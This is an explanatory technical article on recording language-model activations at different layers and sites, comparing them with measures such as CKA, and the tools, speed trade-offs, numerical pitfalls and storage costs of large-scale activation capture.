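# Recording a language model's activations layer by layer and comparing them

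## What is recorded, and what it means to compare layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. The intermediate numbers a model computes along the way, singly or as vectors, are called its activations. Researchers can record them while the model runs on texts they choose, then compare layer 5 with layer 20, or one model's layers with another's.

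People record and compare activations mostly for practical reasons. Some want to find layers that stand out. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with versions that had further training in reasoning, and identified in each pair a run of neighbouring layers, 15–35% of the total, where the two differed most. Others need to choose a layer for a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation vector. The probe in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, can take its input from any layer up to the last. Recorded activations can also help compress a model. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) used them to find directions that hardly vary, deleted those directions, and removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of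 its zero-shot task performance. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model may also want to know which layers changed, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compares a model's layers before and after reinforcement learning.

### One token's path through the model

The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a decoder-only transformer, which means that the computation at each position in the text can use only that position and earlier ones. According to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), its vectors have 768 coordinates, and each of its attention blocks has 12 heads of size 64.

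A token starts as a row number. The model looks up that row in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry, and adds a vector for the token's position. The result, h(0), is a vector of 768 numbers.

The attention block comes next. It is the only step that brings in information from other tokens, and it works on a normalised copy of the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Each head turns the normalised vector into a query of 64 numbers, takes its dot product with a key from this and every earlier position, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the positions' value vectors, and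 maps the average back up to 768 numbers. The sum over the 12 heads is the attention output, which the model adds to the unnormalised vector.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) handles each position alone. It normalises the new vector, multiplies it up to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies the result back down to 768. The model adds that too. One layer therefore amounts to

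$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in this one-line form, which hides an asymmetry: attention works from h, while the MLP works from h + a. After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

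Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In their terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

After layer 20, the stream is the embedding plus forty added vectors, and after layer 21 it is the same sum plus two more. This overlap alone will make neighbouring layers look alike, particularly if the additions are small relative to the total. In masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the residual connection carries much larger vectors than attention adds. The stream vector also grows longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirmed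 this over 10 million tokens, and therefore subtracted each layer's mean vector before measuring the angle between a token's vectors at adjacent layers.

### Sites

A site is the exact place in a layer where someone reads a vector out. The usual tool is a hook, a function that receives the output of one part of the model as it runs. These are the main places to put one, with widths for the small GPT-2:

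| Site | What the vector holds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | The embedding plus everything earlier layers added | 768 |
| Query, key or value of one head | That head's working vectors | 64 |
| Attention output | Only what this layer's heads add | 768 |
| Residual stream after attention | The two rows of width 768 above, summed | 768 |
| MLP neurons | The widened vector after the nonlinearity | 3,072 |
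| MLP output | Only what this layer's MLP adds | 768 |
| Residual stream after the layer | The full running total | 768 |

Comparing the MLP outputs of two layers compares what each MLP adds to the residual stream, while comparing the stream just after each MLP compares the totals accumulated up to that point. The choice of recording point can reverse a finding. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded the residual stream in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B before attention, after attention and after the MLP. At the layer the paper treats as a bottleneck, effective rank (roughly, the number of directions over which the vectors spread) rose by about 5% across the attention block and fell by about 7% across the MLP. The rise and the fall appeared in all six combinations of model and dataset, though the confidence intervals are wide (1–11% and 2–13%). The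 two changes largely cancel, so recording only the stream entering and leaving the layer would have mostly hidden them.

How similar retrained models appear also depends on the recording site. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares models of the same architecture from separate training runs and finds that the residual stream agrees across runs more closely than the attention heads feeding it do. But sometimes the site matters little. In *The Reasoning Trap*, the curves for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output before and after reinforcement learning all decline smoothly with depth, with the MLP curve slightly below the attention curve.

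Names for sites are not standard, which causes confusion. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "layer-only activations" for the attention output before the model adds it to the residual stream, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean the output of the whole layer. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by listing 11 sites per layer in order of computation: the normalised input to attention, the queries, keys and values, the heads' combined result before and after the output matrix, and five more in the feed-forward block. Their list includes normalised copies of the residual stream but not the raw stream.

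Some recent models do not fit the update formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream made of several vectors, with learned mixing among them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four of these vectors, or streams, so "the residual stream after layer 20" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies a stream or mixture. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that a typical attention or MLP block in this model effectively uses about two streams, and that the dominant one changes from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A different design, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on, replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of the embedding and all earlier outputs.

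### The activation matrix

Running the model on a set of texts and stacking the vectors read at one site gives the activation matrix X. It has n rows, one per vector, and d columns, one per coordinate of the site. For GPT-2's residual stream, d is 768.

A row can represent a token in context or a whole text. Lee and colleagues make every token except padding a row. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the last token of each text, so its 1,000 WikiText passages yield 1,000 rows. The last position is a natural choice in a decoder-only model because only that position can draw on the whole text. A third option is to average the vectors over each text. For 100 texts of 200 tokens each, n is 20,000 if every token is a row and 100 with either of the other methods.

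Each site gets its own matrix. If the rows are in the same order in every matrix, row 57 of the matrix for layer 5 and row 57 of the matrix for layer 20 belong to the same token of the same text. The matrices may differ in width.

### Three questions about two layers

Suppose X comes from one layer and Y from another. People ask at least three different questions about them, and often use the word "similar" for all of them.

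One way to compare two layers is to check whether their values have the same distribution. This comparison is unpaired, meaning that it treats the rows as two clouds of points and ignores which input produced which point, so shuffling the rows of Y doesn't change the result. Typical measures are the average vector length, the spread of each coordinate, or some distance between the clouds.

Another question is whether layers X and Y arrange the same inputs alike. For example, two sentences about rivers might lie close together and far from a sentence about tax in both layers. Each row of X must be paired with the row of Y for the same input, so shuffling the rows of Y makes the comparison invalid. The standard measures are centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how well two layers' patterns of similarity among inputs match, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which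 finds the most correlated pairs of directions. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) explains that CKA can compare layers of different widths because it uses the n-by-n table of similarities between inputs, whose size doesn't depend on the number of columns.

Comparing layers can also mean asking whether they do the same work, so that one could replace the other without changing the model's output. Activations alone cannot answer this. Researchers have to remove, swap or alter something in the model and see whether the output changes.

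A rotated copy pulls the three apart. Let Y = XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. In two dimensions, take the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) and turn them by 45 degrees. They become (7.07, 7.07) and (−0.71, 0.71). The lengths are still 10 and 1 and the angle between them is still a right angle. In general

$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

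so the table of similarities among inputs is identical, and CKA equals exactly 1.

The distribution of values, on the other hand, has changed: the largest coordinate was 10 and is now about 7. In real models the change can be dramatic. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which a typical layer had 20–60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with outlying values. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for the heaviness of a distribution's tails that equals 3 for a Gaussian, and found it far above 3 for the values within each token's vector. After a random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3. (Some unpaired statistics, such as the distribution of lengths, would not have noticed the rotation.)

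Whether Y can replace X in the model depends on the weights of the later layers. If we feed Y to the next layer in place of X, the output will generally be wrong, because that layer's weights suit the coordinates of X. If we rotate those weights and everything downstream to match Y, the output is exactly the same as before. The recorded data doesn't include the weights, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

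Experiments in less artificial settings show the same thing. *First Attentions Last* (2025) measured CKA between successive GPT-2 blocks and concluded that one attention output has limited influence on the MLP's input, because the stream already holds the attention outputs of all earlier blocks. Yet cutting the direct link from attention to the MLP in every block caused a significant loss of quality, though less than removing attention altogether. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the conclusion was about one attention output and the experiment cut every link at once. But nobody could have predicted the size of the loss from the similarity scores.

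Lee and colleagues had more success moving from comparison to intervention. They used a CKA-based analysis to pick out a span of layers in each reasoning-trained model, then copied the span's weights into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, with no further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems they had used to choose the span, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying equally wide spans that missed the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. In a similar test on a medical model, copying its span into the parent model raised medical accuracy by 6.4 points, but copying the parent's layers into the medical model did not measurably lower its accuracy. So whether two spans of layers do the same work may depend on which model receives the copy.

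### Shared and unshared coordinates

Within one model, coordinate 300 of the residual stream after layer 5 is the same slot as coordinate 300 after layer 6, because layer 6 adds its output to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls the stream a common coordinate system for this reason. It therefore makes sense to subtract a token's vector at layer 5 from its vector at layer 6, or to take the angle between them. Attention and MLP outputs can be compared across layers in the same way, since they are added to the same slots. MLP neurons have no such shared coordinates, so neuron 300 of layer 5 does not correspond to neuron 300 of layer 6. A single neuron is still more likely to mean something by itself because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

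Two separately trained models share no such slots, even if their widths match, again because of rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that a transformer with RMSNorm gives identical outputs if the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream are multiplied by a rotation matrix Q, and every matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied by the inverse of Q. This rotates the stream everywhere. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalisation still scales it by the same amount. Each block undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and restores it when it writes back, so the sums still match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) contains a proof of the same equality. LayerNorm complicates this slightly because it subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large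 Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

Training optimizes a model's outputs, which are the same for all these rotated versions. Nothing therefore makes two runs from different random starting points settle on the same coordinates, and subtracting one model's vectors from the other's is meaningless. Both models can be given the same inputs, so comparisons between models usually rely on pairing activations by input. Real models may also differ by more than a rotation. According to *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, CKA, which ignores rotation and overall scale, can understate the similarity of two training runs that are related by some other transformation.

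The outlying coordinates complicate this picture a little, since the rotation argument implies that no coordinate should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out LayerNorm and, less conclusively, rounding error as the cause. They then suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The later post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the mechanism. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. This makes some coordinates special within a model but does not line them up between models, because Adam treats all coordinates by the same rule and would work the same way if they were in another order.

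Models that descend from the same pretrained weights, however, start with the same coordinates, and fine-tuning may not change those coordinates much. The grafts by Lee and colleagues are indirect evidence that it often does not. Layers from one descendant improved another without any retraining, which would have been unlikely if the two used very different coordinates.

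## Reading activations out of a running model

To record an activation, software has to copy it out of the GPU's memory before the model overwrites it. This takes about ten lines of code for a small model and a few hundred texts, but a lot of engineering for a trillion-parameter model and billions of tokens, because fast inference software gets part of its speed from discarding intermediate results as soon as it can. Several teams have built tools to do this. Nearly all the published speed figures come from these teams timing their own tools against the others, so the exact margins may be unreliable.

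### Hooks

PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, treats a model as a nest of modules, from the whole network down to single attention blocks, MLPs and normalisation steps. A forward hook can go on any module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's input and output every time the module runs. This code records the residual stream after one layer of a Llama-style model from Hugging Face's Transformers library:

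```python
store = []

def save(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    store.append(h.detach().to("cpu", copy=True))

handle = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(save)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(input_ids, attention_mask=mask)
handle.remove()

X = store[0][mask.bool().cpu()]
```

The last line keeps only the real tokens, which leaves an activation matrix with one row per token.

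Most of these lines prevent a common fault. Without `no_grad` or `detach`, every saved tensor keeps in memory the intermediate results that PyTorch would need to compute gradients, and memory soon runs out. Leaving the copies on the GPU also uses up memory, but more slowly. A batch of 64 texts of 512 tokens, in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, produces 8.6 GB of residual-stream vectors in a 16-bit format. Forgetting to remove the hook is arguably worse, because it causes no error and the old hook appends the next experiment's tensors to the old list.

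Texts in a batch usually differ in length, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the model computes vectors at those positions too. These vectors are meaningless and easy to overlook, but they enter every average unless someone removes them. Padding also matters when keeping only the last token of each text, because if it is on the right, the last position of a shorter text holds a padding token.

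Another mistake is to hook the output of a normalisation module to record the residual stream. That output is a normalised copy, and the stream itself is the module's input. Hooks can access only what enters and leaves a module. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, count this restriction among the main weaknesses of PyTorch hooks. In Llama-style code, for instance, the stream between attention and MLP is the result of a plain addition and not the output of any module. A pre-hook, which receives a module's input, can still capture it at the normalisation module that runs next.

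### Three libraries

Many people never write a hook, because Hugging Face's library returns "hidden states" on request, meaning the embedding and the residual stream after each layer. The library can also return attention weights and the final scores over the vocabulary, but according to Yu and colleagues it has no such option for queries, keys, values or MLP activations. Entry 0 of the hidden states is the embedding, so the output of `layers[20]` is entry 21. In many models, only the last entry has gone through the final normalisation. A plot of vector length against depth will then show a sudden change at the last layer that comes from the normalisation rather than from what the layer added.

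TransformerLens replaces the model's code with its own implementation, which has named hook points at nearly every step, including each head's queries and keys, the attention weights and the MLP neurons. The names are the same for every model, which makes comparisons easier, but somebody has to port each new architecture. Its standard loading function also rewrites the weights by default. It folds the learned scales of the normalisation steps into neighbouring matrices and removes the mean from whatever each block writes to the residual stream. The model's output probabilities stay the same, but the recorded residual stream differs from the one in the original model. Comparing a TransformerLens recording of one model with a Hugging Face recording of another would therefore mix differences between the models with differences caused by rewriting the weights.

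nnsight leaves the original code in place. The user writes a block of Python that refers to modules by name, marks the inputs or outputs to save, and can change them as well. It has roughly the reach of PyTorch hooks, with less bookkeeping.

### Prefill and decode

When a model generates text, a hook fires once as the model processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then once for each new token, a stage called decode. During decode, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each step only has to process the newest token.

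*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic, while decode is limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory. Prefill is much faster per token than decode.

A token's activations in a decoder-only model are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model is generating the text or processing it afterwards. Researchers who want activations from a model's own answers can therefore generate the answers first, without recording, and then run the finished texts through prefill, as Goodfire did. This doesn't work when they need to act during generation, such as to stop a harmful answer halfway.

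### Why hooks fail in inference engines

Goodfire gives 100 tokens per second as a plausible speed for a naive set-up. At that speed, 3 billion tokens would take almost a year. Large jobs therefore use inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that run models for many users at once. Their optimisations break most of the assumptions behind the ten lines of code above.

Inference engines merge waiting requests into one batch and lay their tokens end to end. Requests of 5, 300 and 12 tokens become a single matrix of 317 rows, with nothing to mark where one text stops and the next begins. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and process them in separate passes, so one document can arrive in several pieces, each surrounded by tokens from other requests. A saved vector can be used in a paired comparison only after someone has identified which text it came from and at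 what position.

When a large model runs on several GPUs with tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs combine their partial results at fixed points in each layer. Hooks that record before one of these points capture partial results, which the researcher must then combine. After that point, every GPU holds an identical copy of the activations, so saving all of them wastes space.

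Ordinary hooks don't fire when an engine replays a CUDA graph, because Python code does not run during the replay. Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation separately, which takes a noticeable share of the time when the operations are short, as in decode. With a CUDA graph, the engine captures the whole sequence of operations once and replays it without the CPU launching each one. Turning CUDA graphs off makes the hooks work again but slows generation.

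The residual stream may not exist as a single tensor. *VERS* (2026), which edits activations in Qwen3-1.7B, notes that vLLM keeps a layer's latest output and the accumulated residual as separate tensors, and that only their sum is the full stream. A hook that saves just one of them appears to work but records incomplete activations. Caching can also leave gaps without warning. When two prompts start with the same tokens, an engine may reuse the stored keys and values and skip those tokens in the second prompt, so there are no activations to record for them.

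### Goodfire's pipeline

Goodfire modified SGLang to collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens (about 33 TB after compression). Two choices made this much easier. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution, where the eight GPUs have already combined their results. It also ran the model without CUDA graphs, because it needed only prefill, where they matter less.

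The remaining problem was getting data off the GPU without making the model wait. When the forward pass reaches the chosen layer, it copies the tensor into a staging buffer, a block of GPU memory that Goodfire set aside beforehand. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU. The program then puts a small record into a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that reuses its slots, and the model continues running. The record holds a reference to the staged tensor, the information needed to trace its tokens, and a marker that signals to other code when the copy has finished.

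A separate CPU thread reads the records. It waits until the staged copy is complete, then transfers the tensor to pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system keeps in place so the GPU can send data there directly. Another thread then does the slow work of compressing the data and writing it to disk.

This last thread also splits each merged batch back into separate texts, finds each token's position in the document by adding its offset within the chunk to the chunk's position, and labels each piece so that later programs can join them. It has to account for whether the engine was in prefill or decode, because some of SGLang's metadata fields, such as the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in the two phases.

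The server reached 14,000 tokens per second on a node with eight GPUs. Ten nodes could finish the job in about six hours, whereas Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The post doesn't include the server's speed with recording switched off, so the overhead of recording is unknown.

### DMI-Lib's design

Yu and colleagues wanted a more general tool that could record any tensor, in decode as well as prefill, with CUDA graphs left on. Their tool, DMI-Lib, replaces the Python hook with a small module called a HookPoint, which a developer can insert anywhere in the model's code with two lines. When the model reaches it, the HookPoint launches a GPU operation that copies the tensor into a ring buffer in GPU memory. Because the copy is a GPU operation and not a Python function, the engine captures it in the CUDA graph and replays it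 with the rest of the graph.

After each copy, the GPU writes a short descriptor to a second ring buffer that the CPU can check with little overhead. The descriptor contains only the location and length of the data and a flag showing that the data is ready. A CPU thread polls these flags and fetches the tensors in groups through pinned memory.

DMI-Lib tracks where each tensor came from differently than Goodfire does. Before each step, the engine already has a list of the requests and tokens in the batch and the HookPoints that will run. DMI-Lib writes this information into a CPU-side queue in the order the tensors will come out. It then matches each arriving tensor to the entry at the head of the queue. With several GPUs, each one exports its own labeled pieces, and the user assembles them later.

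The speed of the link between GPU and CPU still limits recording. When a model produces recorded tensors faster than the link can carry them, the buffer fills, and the user must either slow the model down or drop some requests from the recording. Yu and colleagues tested prefill alone with all 325 hooks on, including those for attention weights. The run took about seven to eight times as long with DMI-Lib as without recording, and about nine times as long with ordinary PyTorch hooks. Dropping some requests from the recording reduced DMI-Lib's overhead from 692% to 56%.

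### How fast the tools are

Under less extreme conditions, DMI-Lib adds little running time. Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests sampled from two sets of real chatbot conversations through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100 GPU, using Hugging Face's library as the engine. With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time, compared with 34–60% for PyTorch hooks and 54–71% for nnsight. The test kept DMI-Lib's database in memory, so these figures exclude the time needed to write to disk. In a separate run, a database on disk added 4.9%.

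A smaller experiment in the same paper shows where the time goes. It timed single steps of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 texts of 128 tokens each:

| Method | Added time in prefill | Added time in decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks in place of its GPU buffers | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in output | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

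The Hugging Face row is the most instructive because PyTorch hooks have two problems. First, the model is idle while activations are transferred. This matters most in prefill, where a step here handles 8,192 tokens, compared with 64 in decode, and so produces 128 times as much data. Second, the hooks are Python callbacks, which slow decode the most because they prevent the use of CUDA graphs.

Inference engines have started to offer built-in activation recording. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes a feature introduced in vLLM 0.18.0 that grew out of speculative decoding, a method in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The new feature uses it to send the hidden states to a fake draft model,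 which computes nothing and stores them in its own KV cache. Another component then writes them to disk. Because vLLM already manages cache memory across chunks, merged batches and shared prefixes, it also handles the bookkeeping for the stored states. But the feature saves only hidden states and only for prompt tokens, and in its first version the model has to wait for the writes.

DMI-Lib's developers have since compared it with vLLM's feature in ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. They ran prefill for Qwen3-4B on one A100 GPU and excluded storage overhead. At a batch size of 32, vLLM's feature reduced throughput by 41.7% and DMI-Lib reduced it by 2.7%, though DMI-Lib was recording about 13 times as much data per token. At a batch size of 1, the reductions were 20.4% and 14.0%. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* adds that DMI-Lib also records during decode. DMI-Lib's repository,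 *DMI*, describes the software as a research preview and lists support for only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM, records only the residual stream but copes with very large models spread over several machines. Its developers generated 1,000 completions for prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions, using the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B on a single GPU, and recorded one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. Most of the lead over Hugging Face therefore comes from vLLM itself, which would have been about ten times as fast on this task with no recording at all. The developers also point out that they ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool,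 and that a version of nnsight then in development looked much faster. In a provisional test it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds the recording code into vLLM before the engine captures its CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues tested nine interpretability methods, some of which read activations and some of which change them, on four models with 250 chatbot prompts. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. To compare OrigaMI with older tools, they added a vector to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The time between generated tokens rose by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens. Differences of about one percent mean little in any of these tests, because Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some of the methods switched on, which Blum and colleagues attribute to an accidental change in memory layout.

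Two newer releases have less evidence behind them. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, published on 31 August, Lin (2026) announced the engine behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. The engine runs on vLLM by default and gives 34 recording sites the same names across architectures, including models with several residual streams. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about seven times the speed on one interpretability method. Again, much of this gain probably comes from vLLM itself.

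The other is a rewritten plug-in from IBM. Yu and colleagues tested the original version, vLLM Hook, and found it unusably slow. At one request per second, users waited 152–252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12–34 without the plug-in. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version from November that keeps CUDA graphs on and copies activations into fixed buffers for each layer. The paper describes the slowdown in decode as small but gives no figures. Yu and colleagues' measurements don't apply to the new version, and nobody seems to have published new ones.

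The competing teams disagree about which tool is fastest, but their results all show that tools are slow when they run Python in the middle of the forward pass or pause the model during a transfer. Tools that copy activations within the GPU and export them in the background are faster. The difference hardly matters for a few thousand short texts, where a plain hook is fine.

### When recording changes the numbers

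Most models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range and low precision. Between 1 and 2, for example, the numbers it can represent are 1/128 apart. To save time, compilers fuse several operations into one GPU program, or kernel, which can hold intermediate results at higher precision and round only at the end. A recording point between fused operations forces the kernel to stop and write the intermediate result to memory in bf16, and the model then continues from the rounded number.

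Yu and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM by comparing the model's output with and without each hook. In bf16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the output, while hooks on the values, the attention output and the MLP left it bit-for-bit identical. In 32-bit precision, no hook that they could place changed the output. So queries and keys recorded in bf16 come from a very slightly different model than the one that runs without hooks. The change is probably too small to affect an average over thousands of tokens, but it could flip the choice between two almost equally likely next tokens, after which the generated texts diverge.

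Attention weights are harder to record because FlashAttention, the standard method for computing attention, never writes them to the GPU's main memory. For a text of 16,000 tokens and a layer with 32 heads, the full table of weights would take 16 GB in bf16. FlashAttention instead works through the earlier tokens in blocks, keeps a running total, and adds each block's contribution to the output before discarding its scores.

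One workaround is to switch to the older "eager" attention, which does write out the table. This uses more memory and time, and it also changes the result. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) measured both approaches against a 64-bit reference. In the worst of its test conditions, the attention output had an average error of 0.0035 with the table written out in bf16 and 0.00048 with fused kernels. For the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, the errors differed by more than a thousandfold. Both methods still ranked the heads almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.998, so a study that only needs to find which heads attend most broadly could use either.

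There are ways to get attention weights without the full table. vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys of selected heads and recomputes their weights afterwards. OrigaMI modifies the fused kernel itself so that it exports only the large weights. The weight that a query places on token c is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where s is the raw score and the sum runs over all the tokens the query can attend to. Partway through, the kernel knows only part of the sum. But every term is positive, so the sum can only grow, and a token's share can only shrink. The kernel can therefore drop any token whose share is already below a chosen threshold, and check the rest at the end. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 100 tokens per query can have a weight of 0.01 or more, however long the text is. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, this increased the time between generated tokens by 4.9%, compared with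 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

Different software can produce different activations even without any hooks. GeometricAGI (2026) replaced only the RMSNorm kernel in Qwen3-0.6B with another implementation of the same formula. The hidden states and output probabilities drifted because each small deviation enters the residual stream and passes through every later layer. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, reports that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. When two MLPs have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can change which one receives the token, and the activations then change by far more than the rounding error.

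When someone records one model with Hugging Face's library and another with vLLM, some of the difference between the two activation matrices will come from the software. Schmitt-Ulms mentions small mismatches between the two programs as a source of bugs in training draft models. Lin checked interp-engine's output on more than 50 models against other tools and found several cases in which the other tool was wrong. A simple precaution is to record the same model on the same few texts with both programs. Any difference between those two matrices is due to the software, and a difference between models has to be clearly larger than that to count as evidence that the models differ.

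## What storage costs, and what can be kept instead

The size of a recording is the product of five numbers:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{sites} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The formula counts sites per layer. If their widths differ, each needs its own calculation.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. Recording the stream once per layer in a 16-bit format, which uses 2 bytes per number, takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or 256 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). Ten million tokens take about 2.6 TB. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Scope* that a token of text needs only 2 bytes, while its vector at a single layer needs 8 KiB, 4,096 times as much.

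The number of tokens is usually the easiest factor to cut. Potter and colleagues kept activations for only the last token of each of their 1,000 passages, which would take 262 MB in this model. Jumelet's *diagNNose* (2020), an early library for recording activations, can save only the positions that matter to an experiment, such as the verb in each sentence.

### Four large recordings

The largest published recordings were made to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes the data for an earlier SAE project on a one-layer model. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026),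 in *CLT-Forge*, trained a related kind of network that predicts the MLP outputs of many layers from features they share. The calculations below check the formula against these three recordings and Goodfire's run. They use the models' published widths and assume 2 bytes per number for the last two rows.

| Recording | Tokens | Layers × sites × width × bytes | Formula gives | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
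| Lieberum and colleagues, one site of Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 1 × 1 × 3,584 × 4 | 104 TiB | about 100 TiB |
| Anthropic, one-layer model | 100 billion | 1 × 1 × 512 × 2 | 102 TB | 100 TB |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | 1 × 1 × 7,168 × 2 | 43 TB | about 33 TB, compressed |
| Draye and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 300 million | 16 × 1 × 2,048 × 2 | 19.7 TB | about 20 TB |

The first two rows match (a TiB is about 1.1 TB). Goodfire's post doesn't give the number format, but if it was 16-bit, compression reduced the size by 23%, which is plausible.

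Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations at three sites in every layer of the 9B and 2B models. For 8 billion tokens each, the formula gives about 18 PiB (1 PiB is 1,024 TiB), and they report about 17 PiB. Longer runs for some SAEs, a few layers of a 27B model and spare tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

The figures in the last row are uncertain. The network that Draye and colleagues trained learns to predict each MLP's output from its input, so it needs two sites per layer, which would take 39 TB in 16-bit. The 20 TB they report is consistent with one site at 2 bytes per number or two sites at 1 byte. They report that compression reduced this to around 4 TB, a factor of 5, but the best ratio they give is 3.6, which would leave 5.6 TB. The 4 TB is therefore only a rough guide to what compression can achieve.

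### Storing or recomputing

Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations because they expected to reuse them often, retraining SAEs with settings they had not fixed in advance. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10–100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. That ratio reflects Google's own costs, however, so a group that rents storage by the month can't assume it. Lieberum and colleagues also say that recomputing is better when disk space is limited or the disks are slow.

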